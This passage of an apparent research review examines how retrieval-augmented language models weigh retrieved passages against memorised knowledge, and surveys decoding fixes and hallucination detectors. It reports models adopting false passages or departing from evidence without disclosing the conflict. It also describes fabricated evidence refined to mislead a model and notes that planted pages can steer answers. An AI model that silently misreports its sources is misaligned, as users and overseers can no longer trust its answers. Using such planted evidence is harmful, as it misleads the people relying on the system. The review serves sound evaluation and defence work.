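Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found the same pattern in newer models. The test used 450 facts, mostly about films, books and other creative works, with Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for how common a fact is in training data. Each "document" was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director. In one condition the model saw only this sentence and the question. In the other, the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer, and the prompt then announced that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer, in percent:

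| Model | Document alone, obscure facts | Document alone, well-known facts | After own answer, obscure facts | After own answer, well-known facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 98.7 | 95.3 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 94.6 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7 | 97.3 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 64.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7 | 72.0 | 84.6 | 53.8 |

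When given only the document, every model except Llama nearly always followed it, even on well-known facts. Once the model's own answer was in the conversation, the document was much less likely to override well-known facts, except with Gemini. DeepSeek's rates are low partly because it hedged, giving neither answer about a quarter of the time.

A model that opens its reasoning trace with a remembered answer puts that answer into its own input before it has worked through the passages. This could make the model more likely to override the passages, though Jeripity Venkata did not test this.

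Instructions can remove the effect. When Jeripity Venkata told five models to use only the document, all of them did so every time on a sample of 100 facts. *In RAG We Trust? (2026)* reports a similar result for a model told to answer only from its context. When given true but irrelevant passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it got 83.7% of answers right with no passages and no such instruction.

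*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Barak Or, 2026) seems to contradict this. The study replaced the answer in each passage with an invented one and told the models to rely on the text. It still reported override rates of 47.1% for GPT-4o mini, 42.5% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and about a third for two smaller Qwen models. But these rates are based on probabilities, not on the answers the models wrote. A case counted as an override if the original answer kept an average probability above 5% per token, even if the model strongly favoured the new answer.

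Swapping one name also leaves the rest of the passage pointing to the original answer. Jeripity Venkata uses this to explain why two older results differ. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages, and models kept their own answer about 47% of the time. For *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023), ChatGPT wrote a whole passage supporting each false answer, and models followed about 96% of these passages. The explanation is reasonable, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it by giving the same models both kinds of passage.

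Most of these tests only require a model to repeat a fact, and reasoning from one seems to be harder. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) tested models on premises that contradicted what they had learned. The models scored close to 50%, about what guessing would achieve, and sometimes used what they had learned and sometimes the premises. Further training barely helped, although it raised accuracy to about 90% when the premises were new but did not contradict what the models had learned.

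Yu and colleagues also intervened inside a Pythia model with 384 attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found one head whose output favoured the memorized capital. When they reversed and slightly shrank this head's contribution, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose to 88% and the share of memorized answers fell to 4%. The head therefore influences which source the model uses, but it may not have the same effect in other settings. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports later research showing that heads can swap roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly.

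The effect of model size is less clear. Larger models relied more on memory in Yu and colleagues' test, which included models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, and so did the largest Qwen model in Or's test. But *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) identifies poor use of retrieved passages as the main bottleneck in small models. A larger model may read passages better and still be more likely to rely on what it learned in training.

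### Repetition and order

A model can also use its passages but weigh them badly. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, January 2026) tested this on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Each question came with an average of about nine web documents, with some on each side.

The models first answered without documents. Naphade then gave them up to ten documents that opposed their answer. In one condition these came from different sources, and in the other they were paraphrases of a single document. On a sample of 200 questions, the paraphrases changed the answer more often in all four models:

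| Model | Answer changed, distinct documents | Answer changed, paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

A careful reader would not treat ten versions of one article as more evidence than the article itself. Naphade compares the model's behavior to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe statements they have heard repeatedly.

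Distinct documents were more persuasive at first, though, and repetition overtook them only as the number of documents grew. When distinct documents changed an answer, it took 1.3 to 1.5 of them on average, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. A language model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were paragraphs from web pages, so clearer prose may explain part of the preference for repetition. Order had a small effect, with Llama 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the supporting document came first.

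Naphade also concludes that written reasoning rationalizes the bias instead of correcting it. Prompting the models to reason step by step shifted the average probability of "yes" by less than half a percentage point. However, the prompt for reasoning came after the model had answered, so the small shift is not surprising. Reasoning written before the answer might have a larger effect.

The models were also unreliable at identifying which evidence their answers depended on. Naphade asked Llama to name the document whose removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. Llama was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from guessing among nine documents.

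The results suggest how a model could miss a correct passage in RAG, where several copies of a mistaken article may surround the one passage with the right answer. They do not show this directly, because these questions are contested. Repetition had less influence on Llama when the input already contained a document on each side, though this was less consistent in the smaller models.

### Evidence that does not travel far enough

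Language models process text in layers. At each layer, the model updates a vector for every token, using the vectors of the tokens before it. An attribution graph maps these updates for one answer. Its nodes represent tokens as the model processes them, and each arrow has a number showing how much one node contributed to another. A researcher can follow the arrows back from the answer to see which words in the passages contributed to it and by what route.

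In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (May 2026) built such graphs for Llama 3 8B on three multi-hop datasets, using 500 correct and 500 wrong answers from each. The graphs of correct answers had longer paths, more connections, and influence spread over more tokens than those of wrong answers, which were more fragmented and dominated by a few tokens. Correct answers also involved more activity in the middle layers, where models tend to combine information from different parts of the text. Qwen3 8B showed a similar contrast.

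This fits multi-hop questions, where a model needs several steps to combine two passages. A short path could mean that it copied a likely-looking phrase instead. But the comparison does not show that short paths cause errors. The right and wrong answers belong to different questions, and an easier question might produce both a deeper graph and a correct answer. The retriever also supplied a fixed amount of text per question, which may not have contained the answer, so some wrong answers may be due to missing evidence.

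The way the graphs are made limits them too. Guo and colleagues replaced parts of the network with simpler stand-ins and froze the attention at its original values. This lets them add up the contributions of different tokens, but a graph cannot show why the model attended to one passage and not another. Each arrow is a causal link in the simplified model, and testing whether it holds in the original model requires intervening on that model.

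Guo and colleagues carried out one intervention, on 667 questions whose input mixed supporting passages with distracting ones. When the model answered wrongly, less information flowed within the question itself, and more flowed from the question to answer words that also appeared in the retrieved text. They interpret this as the model relying too heavily on text that superficially matches the question, which is almost the opposite of parametric override. While the model ran, they strengthened attention within the question and halved attention to the retrieved text in the early layers, and strengthened the question's influence on the answer in later layers. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers.

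The gain is evidence that the balance of attention affects the answer, at least in this model. The three changes were made together, so we can't tell which of them helped. They also targeted attention, not the length or spread of the paths, so they don't show whether deep paths produce correct answers.

*GRIP* (2026) proposes a different internal fault, called query dominance, in which the model's internal state depends mostly on the question and barely changes with the evidence. This is hard to reconcile with an intervention that improved answers by giving the question more weight. Both faults could exist, and one may be more likely when distracting passages are present. ReDeEP, a detection method, suggests another mechanism, in which some attention heads fail to retain information from the passage while other components add stored knowledge.

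### Length alone

Long inputs usually contain more distractions, and the relevant passage is harder to find in them. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether length does harm even without those problems. They put filler between the evidence and the question in arithmetic, multiple-choice and coding problems. To check that a model could still find the evidence, they had it recite the evidence and the question word for word. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B did this perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, yet its accuracy was 24.2% lower than with the short version.

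One of their examples is close to a pure case of misalignment, because the model finds and restates the evidence, then reasons as if it were missing. The problem states that *x*₁ is 100, that *x*₂ equals *x*₁, and that *x*₃ is *x*₂ + 46. Without filler, the model answers 146. With 25,000 blank spaces before the question, it correctly writes that *x*₂ equals 100, but three steps later it writes "we do not have the value of x2".

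Du and colleagues removed possible distractions in stages. They first used essays as filler, then blank spaces, and finally blocked the model from attending to the filler at all. The model then had access to the same words as in the short problem, and only the distance between evidence and question differed. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's accuracy still fell by 20 to 50 percentage points, depending on the task, and Mistral 7B's fell by 8 to 34. In a separate test, they put the blank spaces before the evidence, with the evidence and question side by side. Accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral. They link the effect to training that leaves models biased towards certain positions in the text.

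Larger commercial models held up better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task. Gemini 2.0 lost at most 4 and gained 6 on arithmetic word problems. The published figures for Claude are identical for two tasks, which looks like a copying error, so it is safer to disregard them.

Shortening the input recovers much of the loss. Du and colleagues had models first recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new prompt that contained only the recited text. With about 26,000 tokens of essay filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on a document question-answering benchmark. The method works only if the model can find the evidence.

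This matters more for RAG when the retriever supplies more text. Five passages of 300 tokens total only 1,500 tokens, but Banerjee and colleagues used inputs of 241,000 characters, or tens of thousands of tokens, so length may explain some of the reading errors they found. Even at 3,750 blocked tokens, Llama lost 2 to 11 points. Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one contains the answer, but it can also make the model less likely to use that answer. In *ClashEval*, adding four documents to a correct one reduced the share of cases in which Claude Opus followed the correct document from 90% to 78%, although the extra documents may have distracted the model as well as lengthened the input.

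### Which causes have experiments shown?

The evidence is most direct for input length, because Du and colleagues changed it while keeping the problem the same, and undid much of the damage by shortening the input. Naphade also deliberately changed the input to test repetition and order. The claim that reasoning merely rationalizes the outcome has weaker support, since the models had answered before they reasoned.

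The experiments that altered passages or changed a single attention head show that stored knowledge competes with the retrieved text in parametric override. The evidence on what strengthens stored knowledge is correlational, because none of these researchers varied how often a fact appeared in training. Well-known facts also differ from obscure ones in other ways. For example, a false statement about a famous film is easier to recognise as false than one about an obscure film. A cleaner test would train otherwise identical models on data in which the same fact appears a few times for one model and thousands of times for another.

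The link between deep, distributed paths and correct answers is also a correlation, and only the experiment that changed attention tested a cause. None of these experiments isolates the effect of training methods, such as outcome rewards that ignore whether the reasoning used the passage. The interventions inside the network were all on small open models, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models in use at the end of 2026.

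## Should a model always follow what it retrieves?

Retrieved passages are sometimes wrong, though research on parametric override usually faults a model for departing from them. Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?*, give the example of a user who asks whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and a retriever that returns a page repeating this common misconception. If the model follows the page and answers "yes", it is faithful to its evidence but wrong. The correct answer, "no", doesn't show whether the model noticed the error or simply didn't use the page.

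### How passages mislead

Some retrieved passages are out of date because older pages stay online after new information appears. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that conflicting evidence often misled leading models even after they had retrieved everything they needed.

Other retrieved passages contain honest mistakes. In *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected Reddit posts with factual errors and wrote four-option questions about them. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the questions correctly with no passage but only 12.5% when given the mistaken post, which is below the 25% expected from guessing.

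Someone may also plant a false passage. For *The Facade of Truth* (2026), researchers fabricated evidence for false claims and refined it over five rounds. On the hardest of three test sets, the share of false claims that the model Qwen-turbo recognised as false fell from 97.9% to 52.0%.

These are tests of how badly a false passage can mislead a model. They do not measure how often a working system retrieves one.

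### Three policies

One policy is strict adherence, where the model follows the retrieved text even when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. This suits questions about the document itself, such as when a lawyer asks what a contract provides and wants its terms, however unusual. It also avoids relying on the model's memory, which is often wrong, and makes errors easier to trace, because a wrong answer leads back to a page that someone can correct. However, the model also repeats any errors in the text it retrieves, and anyone who can add a page to the collection can influence the answers.

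Huang and colleagues argue instead for situated faithfulness, in which a model weighs its confidence in the passage against its confidence in its own knowledge. They measure it by asking each question twice, once with a correct passage and once with an incorrect one, and averaging the two accuracies. The highest possible score is the average of 100% and the model's accuracy without passages, since a false passage cannot help with a question the model could not already answer. GPT-4o's highest possible score is 85.4%, but it scored 53.9% with an ordinary RAG prompt. Its score rose by 24.2 points when the prompt warned that the passage might be wrong and let the model weigh both sources.

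Llama 3 8B gained much less from such prompts. Asked which city Richard Daley led as mayor for 21 years, it wrote that Daley was mayor of Chicago from 1955 to 1976. It then noted how detailed the false passage was and answered "Philadelphia". Huang and colleagues trained the model on pairs of reasoning traces, one relying on the right source and one on the wrong source, to make it favor the right one. Its score rose from 53.5% to 62.4%.

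Testing with equal numbers of true and false passages makes scepticism look more useful than it would be in most document collections. On one set of trivia questions, asking GPT-4o mini to reason about both sources raised its accuracy with false passages from 12.3% to 71.3%, but lowered it with true ones from 96.0% to 92.3%. At those rates, asking for this reasoning improves overall accuracy only if more than about 6% of passages are false. A well-kept company handbook may contain fewer false passages than that, but an open web search on a contested subject could easily return more.

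Under the third policy, whether the model follows what it retrieves depends on the user's purpose. The five models Jeripity Venkata tested always followed a false document when told to use nothing else. When they were told instead that the document might contain errors and that they should answer from their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed it 6% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 12%. Llama 4 Maverick still followed it 51% of the time and DeepSeek V3 71%.

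This policy is the most sensible of the three, since neither source should take priority for every question. But users rarely state their purpose, and they may have more than one. A nurse who looks up a dose in a hospital protocol wants the protocol's figure, but also wants to know if it looks dangerous.

### Context-aware decoding

In 2023, Shi, Han and colleagues, in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed a way to make a model follow its passages more closely without retraining it. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Context-aware decoding computes the logits twice, with and without the passage, and combines them:

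score = (1 + α) × logit with the passage − α × logit without it

The operator chooses α. At zero the formula has no effect, and higher values give more weight to whatever the passage changed. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions where the passage contradicts the model's knowledge.

In their example, a passage lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but an older model still answers that Argentina has won two. Suppose that only the tokens "Two" and "Three" matter. Without the passage, their logits are 5 and 2. With it, they are 4 and 3.5. (These numbers are invented.) The passage has moved the model towards "Three", but not far enough to change its answer. The formula gives:

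| α | Score for "Two" | Score for "Three" | Probability of "Three" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.5 | 38% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.25 | 68% |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 88% |

The passage narrowed the lead of "Two" from 3 points to 0.5, a shift of 2.5. The formula adds α times that shift in favour of "Three", so "Three" overtakes "Two" once α exceeds 0.2.

Suppose a newer model's training data includes the 2022 win, but the retriever returns a page from 2021 that lists only two wins. The same numbers apply with the words swapped. "Three" leads 5 to 2 without the passage and 4 to 3.5 with it, so ordinary decoding gives the right answer. With α at 0.5, the model answers "Two" with 68% probability. The formula amplifies the passage's effect, which can be as large for a false passage as for a true one.

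The original tests could not reveal this problem. One of them, NQ-Swap, uses Longpre and colleagues' passages with swapped names and counts the new name as correct. Context-aware decoding raised the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model's score on this test from 9.6% to 37.7%. The model became more sensitive to evidence, but every answer counted as correct would have been wrong for a user who wanted the true answer.

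*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a model already leans towards a false passage's answer, raising α strengthens that preference without limit. The paper proposes adjusting this weight at each token, favouring the passage if it makes the model more confident and otherwise moving back towards the model's memory. On questions where the model knew the answer and the passage was false, existing methods gave the exact right answer less than 6% of the time, compared with 16% to 33% for the new method, which did no worse when the passage was true. At least two-thirds of its answers to these questions still did not exactly match the right one. Confidence is also an imperfect guide to truth, because a clearly worded falsehood can make a model confident too.

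### Intent-guided decoding

Intent-guided decoding, from August 2026, also takes the user's purpose into account. *When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) distinguishes two modes. In strict mode, the model is prompted to answer only from the passages. In truth mode, it is warned that they may be misleading and prompted to give the factually correct answer.

The method runs the model on the user's full prompt, on a prompt that tells it to follow a short extract from the passages, and on three differently worded prompts with no passages. It first checks whether the answers from memory mostly agree with one another and differ from the extract's answer. If the memory prompts also favour their own answer by at least three to one, and the full prompt does not favour the extract's answer, the system returns the answer from memory. Otherwise, it combines the probabilities for each token:

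*p*(final) ∝ *p*(full prompt) × [*p*(extract) / *p*(memory)]^λ

Context-aware decoding is the special case where the full prompt and the extract prompt are the same and λ is fixed at α. In the general method, λ can also be negative, which moves the answer towards memory. λ stays near zero when the extract and memory predict similar tokens. When they conflict, its sign depends on which source gives the more confident prediction and on a starting level of trust in the passages, which is 0.9 in strict mode and 0.3 in truth mode. The method then reduces λ if the extract gives its answer little support or the answers from memory disagree.

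Jin and colleagues tested five open models on six sets of 500 questions. Three sets had passages that supported the right answer, and three had passages that supported a wrong one. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers in truth mode, where ordinary RAG received the same warning about misleading passages:

| Model | False passages: no passage shown | False passages: ordinary RAG | False passages: intent-guided | True passages: ordinary RAG | True passages: intent-guided |
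|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 70.3 | 17.3 | 65.7 | 84.7 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.8 | 30.0 | 73.9 | 86.2 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6 | 35.6 | 58.8 | 83.7 | 79.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.3 | 13.4 | 42.6 | 71.9 | 69.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 61.1 | 32.5 | 56.9 | 81.3 | 77.3 |

Under ordinary RAG, 57.9% of answers to the false-passage questions followed the passage, despite the warning. Intent-guided decoding reduced this to 22.5%. In strict mode, where the user asked the model to follow the false passage, intent-guided decoding matched or improved on ordinary RAG on all three false-passage sets. On the true-passage sets it usually scored lower, by up to 3.4 points.

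The gains are large, but the false-passage questions suit the method because the models could already answer most of them from memory. Memory is little use for a question about an internal document that was not in their training data. The method also requires several runs of the model for each answer and access to token probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

Stronger models might need less help. GPT-5.5 and Claude largely followed Jeripity Venkata's instruction to ignore the document, although that is easier than judging whether a document is wrong. When Chen and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to override passages that conflicted with established facts, its accuracy on altered passages rose from 63.0% to 73.5%. It rose to 78.1% when they had the model write out both answers, find the premise in conflict and then decide.

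### Masking the misleading detail

Both decoding methods raise or lower the influence of a passage as a whole. But a passage with one wrong detail may still contain useful evidence. *From Extraction to Deduction*, presented at ICML in 2026, proposes Critic-Reasoner, in which a critic model masks only the names or other entities it judges misleading and leaves the surrounding text. A second model, the reasoner, then works out the answer from what remains.

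Suppose a passage about the invented bridges reads: "The Corrow Bridge opened to road traffic in 1943, two years before the Arlen Bridge, which followed in 1936." Copying the date would give the wrong year. The critic would mask 1943, and the reasoner could still work out 1934 from the rest of the sentence. Discarding the whole passage would lose that clue.

The researchers trained the two roles first on worked examples and then on pairs of better and worse reasoning paths. They report a 25.99% accuracy gain on questions with conflicting evidence in adversarial benchmarks such as ConFiQA. The result is promising, but the approach depends on the critic identifying which detail is wrong. In this sentence the dates contradict each other, but in most passages the critic would have to rely on its parametric knowledge, and it could mask a correct answer if that knowledge is out of date. Masking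 also changes the evidence, so the reasoner may be faithful to the edited text while contradicting the original. The system should therefore show users what it removed.

### Open and silent departures

In the earlier test with the false description of falafel, a model might write, "Falafel is made from chickpeas, so the vegan can eat it." A reader would assume this came from the text. Another model might write, "The text describes falafel as containing minced lamb, which is probably an error. Going by the text, the vegan cannot eat it, but ordinary falafel would be fine." Both models depart from the passage, but the second reports it accurately and lets the reader decide whether to rely on it.

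The working definition of misalignment needs an exception for the second case. A step that contradicts a passage should not count as misaligned if the model reports what the passage contains, notes the contradiction and makes clear which claims come from its training. If the user asked for an answer from the text alone, a conclusion based on outside knowledge still breaks that instruction, but the reader can see that and disregard the conclusion. These disclosures must also appear in the answer itself, because many users never see the reasoning trace.

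Models often leave out that notice. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models false documents on questions that all five reliably answered correctly without the documents. Only about a third of responses flagged the conflict. The most common failure was to adopt the false answer without mentioning the conflict, which would not count as misalignment because the answer follows the evidence. Gemini 3.5 Flash and the two open models, from Qwen and DeepSeek, noted the conflict more often in their reasoning than in the explanation they gave the user. Claude Sonnet 5 did the reverse, so a checker that reads only the reasoning or only the explanation will miss some cases.

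In a second test, Luo and colleagues put the false documents into realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet. The models flagged almost all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which users are also least likely to catch.

Asking a model to disclose conflicts between documents does not always work. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen 0.8B, pairs of documents with incompatible answers and told it to describe any conflict before answering. It did so in 35.3% of cases. Separate signals inside the model tracked which document it would follow and whether it would mention the conflict. When they strengthened the disclosure signals in 109 cases where the model had ignored the instruction, it acknowledged the conflict in 46. A model this small may follow instructions poorly in general, so the 35.3% rate probably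 does not apply to leading models. But the separate signals suggest that training a model to choose the right source will not necessarily teach it to disclose a conflict.

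## How is inconsistency with the evidence detected?

When a model departs from its retrieved passages without flagging it, the only way to find out is to compare its output with the evidence. Few users have time for this, so researchers have built detectors that do it automatically. A detector takes the evidence, a text and usually the question, and marks which parts of the text the evidence supports. Researchers designed nearly all of them for finished answers, and reasoning traces are harder to check.

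### Contradicted or merely unsupported

Evidence can entail a statement, contradict it, or do neither. The passages about the two invented bridges contradict "The Corrow Bridge opened to road traffic in 1943", because they give the year as 1934. They neither support nor contradict "The Corrow Bridge has two lanes". A contradicted statement usually needs correcting, while an unsupported one may be true and only need another source. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) call contradicted statements intrinsic hallucinations and unsupported ones extrinsic hallucinations.

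Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAGTruth*, split each kind in two, according to how obvious the fault is. They collected nearly 18,000 responses from six language models, which had answered everyday questions, summarized news articles and described businesses from structured records. Paid annotators then marked every faulty span, meaning a run of words, and gave it one of four types. The examples in this table are invented:

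| Error type | What is wrong with the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evident conflict | It directly contradicts the evidence, often with a wrong name or number | "The Corrow Bridge opened to road traffic in 1943." |
| Subtle conflict | It changes the meaning of the evidence, often through a word with different implications | "Engineers converted the Arlen Bridge to road use in 1936." |
| Evident baseless information | It adds made-up details | "The Corrow Bridge cost £2 million." |
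| Subtle baseless information | It adds inferences, opinions or feelings that go beyond the evidence | "Drivers welcomed the Corrow Bridge." |

The second example is a conflict because "converted" implies that the trains stopped, whereas the passage mentions only that road traffic started.

The distinction between evident and subtle conflicts is loose. One passage in the dataset recommends a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and says the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. A model recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Annotators labelled this an evident conflict, though many readers would miss it. Two annotators labelled each response independently, and their consistency was 91.8% for whole responses but 78.8% for individual spans.

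Baseless information was much more common than conflict, especially in answers to questions, so it matters how a dataset treats statements that are true but unsupported. Niu and colleagues count them as hallucinations, for example when a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the record doesn't mention payment. They separately tag statements that may be true, so that others can apply a looser rule. Chen and colleagues label each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or "supplementary", and count supplementary sentences as faithful. A detector trained on one dataset may therefore learn a stricter standard than one trained on another.

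### Comparing sentences in pairs

Early detectors relied on entailment models, which estimate whether one short text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. To check an answer, a program pairs each sentence of the evidence with each sentence of the answer, scores every pair and combines the scores. One simple way is to take the highest entailment score for each answer sentence and average these. Tamber and colleagues describe two well-known detectors that grew out of this idea. SummaC scores pairs of sentences, while AlignScore compares the text being checked with longer chunks of evidence.

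The output is a score for each sentence or for the whole answer. The models are small, so scoring many pairs takes little compute. However, the method fails when the support for a sentence is spread over several places. For example, neither bridge passage entails "The Corrow Bridge carried road traffic first", because each gives the road date of only one bridge. The correct and incorrect conclusions would both get low entailment scores against each passage. Most answers to multi-hop questions have this problem.

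### Checking claim by claim

A sentence can contain several claims, only one of which is wrong, so many detectors have a language model split the answer into short claims and then check each one against the evidence. RAGAS, a widely used set of RAG metrics, includes a score for the share of claims that the evidence supports. This score weights all claims equally, so an answer with 19 trivial supported claims and one dangerous error scores 0.95.

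Claim checking can also take a lot of computation. *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 claims each. Checking every claim against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks.

MiniCheck is a model with 770 million parameters, trained to use less compute per check. It takes one document and one sentence, and estimates the probability that the document supports everything in the sentence. The sentence counts as supported if that probability is above 0.5. With several documents, support from any one is enough.

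Existing training data had few cases where a checker must combine several sentences of evidence, so Tang and colleagues generated their own. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, and then wrote a document containing these sentences. Leaving out one sentence produced a very similar document that no longer supported the claim. They also removed sentences from real documents, one at a time, and recorded which claims lost their support. Training on such pairs teaches the model, MiniCheck, to check every fact in a sentence. Running MiniCheck on a test set of about 13,000 claims cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4, at 2024 prices.

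MiniCheck assumes that each claim can be supported by a single document. If it received the two bridge passages separately, it would probably reject the correct answer, since neither passage supports it alone. Joining the passages into one input would fix this, but Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their test data did not require reasoning across documents. MiniCheck also gives the same verdict for contradicted and unsupported sentences, and doesn't show which part of the evidence it used.

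Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, keep the two faults apart and link each claim to its evidence. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence of the answer into claims. It does not receive the evidence at this stage, so the evidence cannot influence how it words them.
2. The program divides the evidence into overlapping windows of 25 sentences, and a language model judges each claim against each window. If any window contradicts the claim, the provisional label is "contradicted". Otherwise, one supporting window makes it "entailed". If no window does either, the claim is "baseless".
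3. The language model judges each claim again with all the evidence in its input. For claims labelled entailed or contradicted, it also receives the relevant window as a hint, but it has to find the supporting or contradicting text again.
4. The program flags the whole answer if even one claim is contradicted or baseless.

In the paper's example, the evidence is a set of rules for a free trial. The claim that verified new users can get a single seven-day extension depends on three rules: one limits the extension to the free-trial plan, another limits it to new users who verify their identity, and a third gives its length. The first check uses two-sentence windows, none of which contains all three rules, so it provisionally labels the claim baseless. The second check uses the full text and corrects this. Another claim, that the trial includes priority email support, remains baseless because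 no rule mentions it.

The method outputs a label for each claim, the claim's position in the answer, and the sentences that support or contradict it. Checking an answer with GPT-4o mini as the judge cost about one cent. The method sometimes misses changes in certainty, such as when a source describes something as possible and the answer presents it as fact. It can also flag faithful answers when the evidence is repetitive or contradicts itself.

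*Leveraging Low-Level Symbolic Competences for Unsupervised Grounding in Hallucination Detection* (Vukovic, Lin and colleagues, 2026) checks answers by turning the evidence into a database. A language model stores facts from the passages in tables, writes database queries about the answer, and compares the results with its own first judgement. In one example, the answer being checked said that the passages did not give the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A query returned a typical cost of $100 to $300 per square foot, which showed that the answer was wrong about the passages. A person can inspect each query, but a query cannot confirm a claim if the supporting fact is missing from the tables. In a manual check of 50 documents per task type, the tables captured all the facts in 80% of documents for question answering, 82% for summaries and 94% for structured records.

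### Classifiers that mark spans or score the whole answer

A trained classifier can check an answer without splitting it into claims. In *LettuceDetect*, Kovács and Recski (2025) trained a small language model, ModernBERT, on the labelled responses from RAGTruth. The model takes the passages, question and answer as one input of up to 4,096 tokens and estimates the probability that each token of the answer is unsupported. Neighbouring tokens with a probability above 0.5 form a flagged span. In the sentence that dates the Corrow Bridge to 1943, the model would ideally flag only the year.

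The larger of LettuceDetect's two versions has 396 million parameters and checks an answer in one run, so it takes little compute. But LettuceDetect doesn't provide the evidence behind a flag or distinguish contradictions from unsupported statements. Its input length limit is also a problem for systems that retrieve a lot of text, and the long inputs that Banerjee and colleagues used would not fit.

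HHEM, the model behind Vectara's hallucination leaderboard, also compares the whole answer with the source in a single step, but returns only a consistency score from 0 to 1. An answer that scores below 0.5 counts as inconsistent. The score is convenient for ranking models by how often they fail, but less useful for correcting an answer because it doesn't show where the error is or what type it is. Tamber and colleagues also ran HHEM on separate claims, which narrows down the error's location but requires splitting the answer first.

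Tamber and colleagues report that Vectara also trained the open version of HHEM partly on RAGTruth, though it keeps most training details confidential. RAGTruth labels true but unsupported statements as hallucinations, so both classifiers have probably learned to flag such statements.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge needs no special training. Given the evidence, the answer and the grading criteria in its prompt, it writes a verdict, often with an explanation. The cost depends on the model and the length of the evidence. Some benchmarks use several judges to depend less on any one of them. For example, FACTS Grounding originally combined verdicts from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Developers also use judges to provide rewards in training.

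A judge can also depart from the evidence, just like the model it is grading. For example, a judge given the false passage about falafel and minced lamb may rely on its parametric knowledge and approve the answer that a vegan can eat falafel. A judge may also be stricter or more lenient than a human about background knowledge.

FaithJudge addresses the second problem with examples. To grade a summary of an article, it gives the judge other models' summaries of the same article, together with human annotators' comments on them. The annotators have marked the faulty spans, linked them to the source, and labelled each one:

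- "Unwanted" means that the article contradicts the information or does not support it.
- "Benign" means that the information is missing from the article but world knowledge supports it.
- "Questionable" means that the classification is unclear.

FaithJudge grades a summary using other summaries of the same article, annotated by people, as examples. The examples show which mistakes models tend to make with that article and how strictly people grade them. The summary dataset has 75 articles with ten annotated summaries each. To test FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues had it grade each summary with the other nine as examples.

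FaithJudge's main limitation is that it needs annotated responses to the same source. This suits a leaderboard, where every new model summarizes the same articles, but a working RAG system retrieves different passages for each question, and most of those passages have no annotated responses.

### Reading the model's internal activity

Other detectors examine a language model's internal activity to estimate whether an answer came from the retrieved passages or from knowledge stored in its parameters. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) calculates two scores for each token of the answer.

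The external context score, *E*, measures how closely the current token is related to the text the model attended to. For a given attention head, the program takes the 10% of context tokens that received the most attention and averages their vectors from the last layer. *E* is the cosine similarity between this average and the current token's vector, so it is close to 1 when the two vectors point in nearly the same direction.

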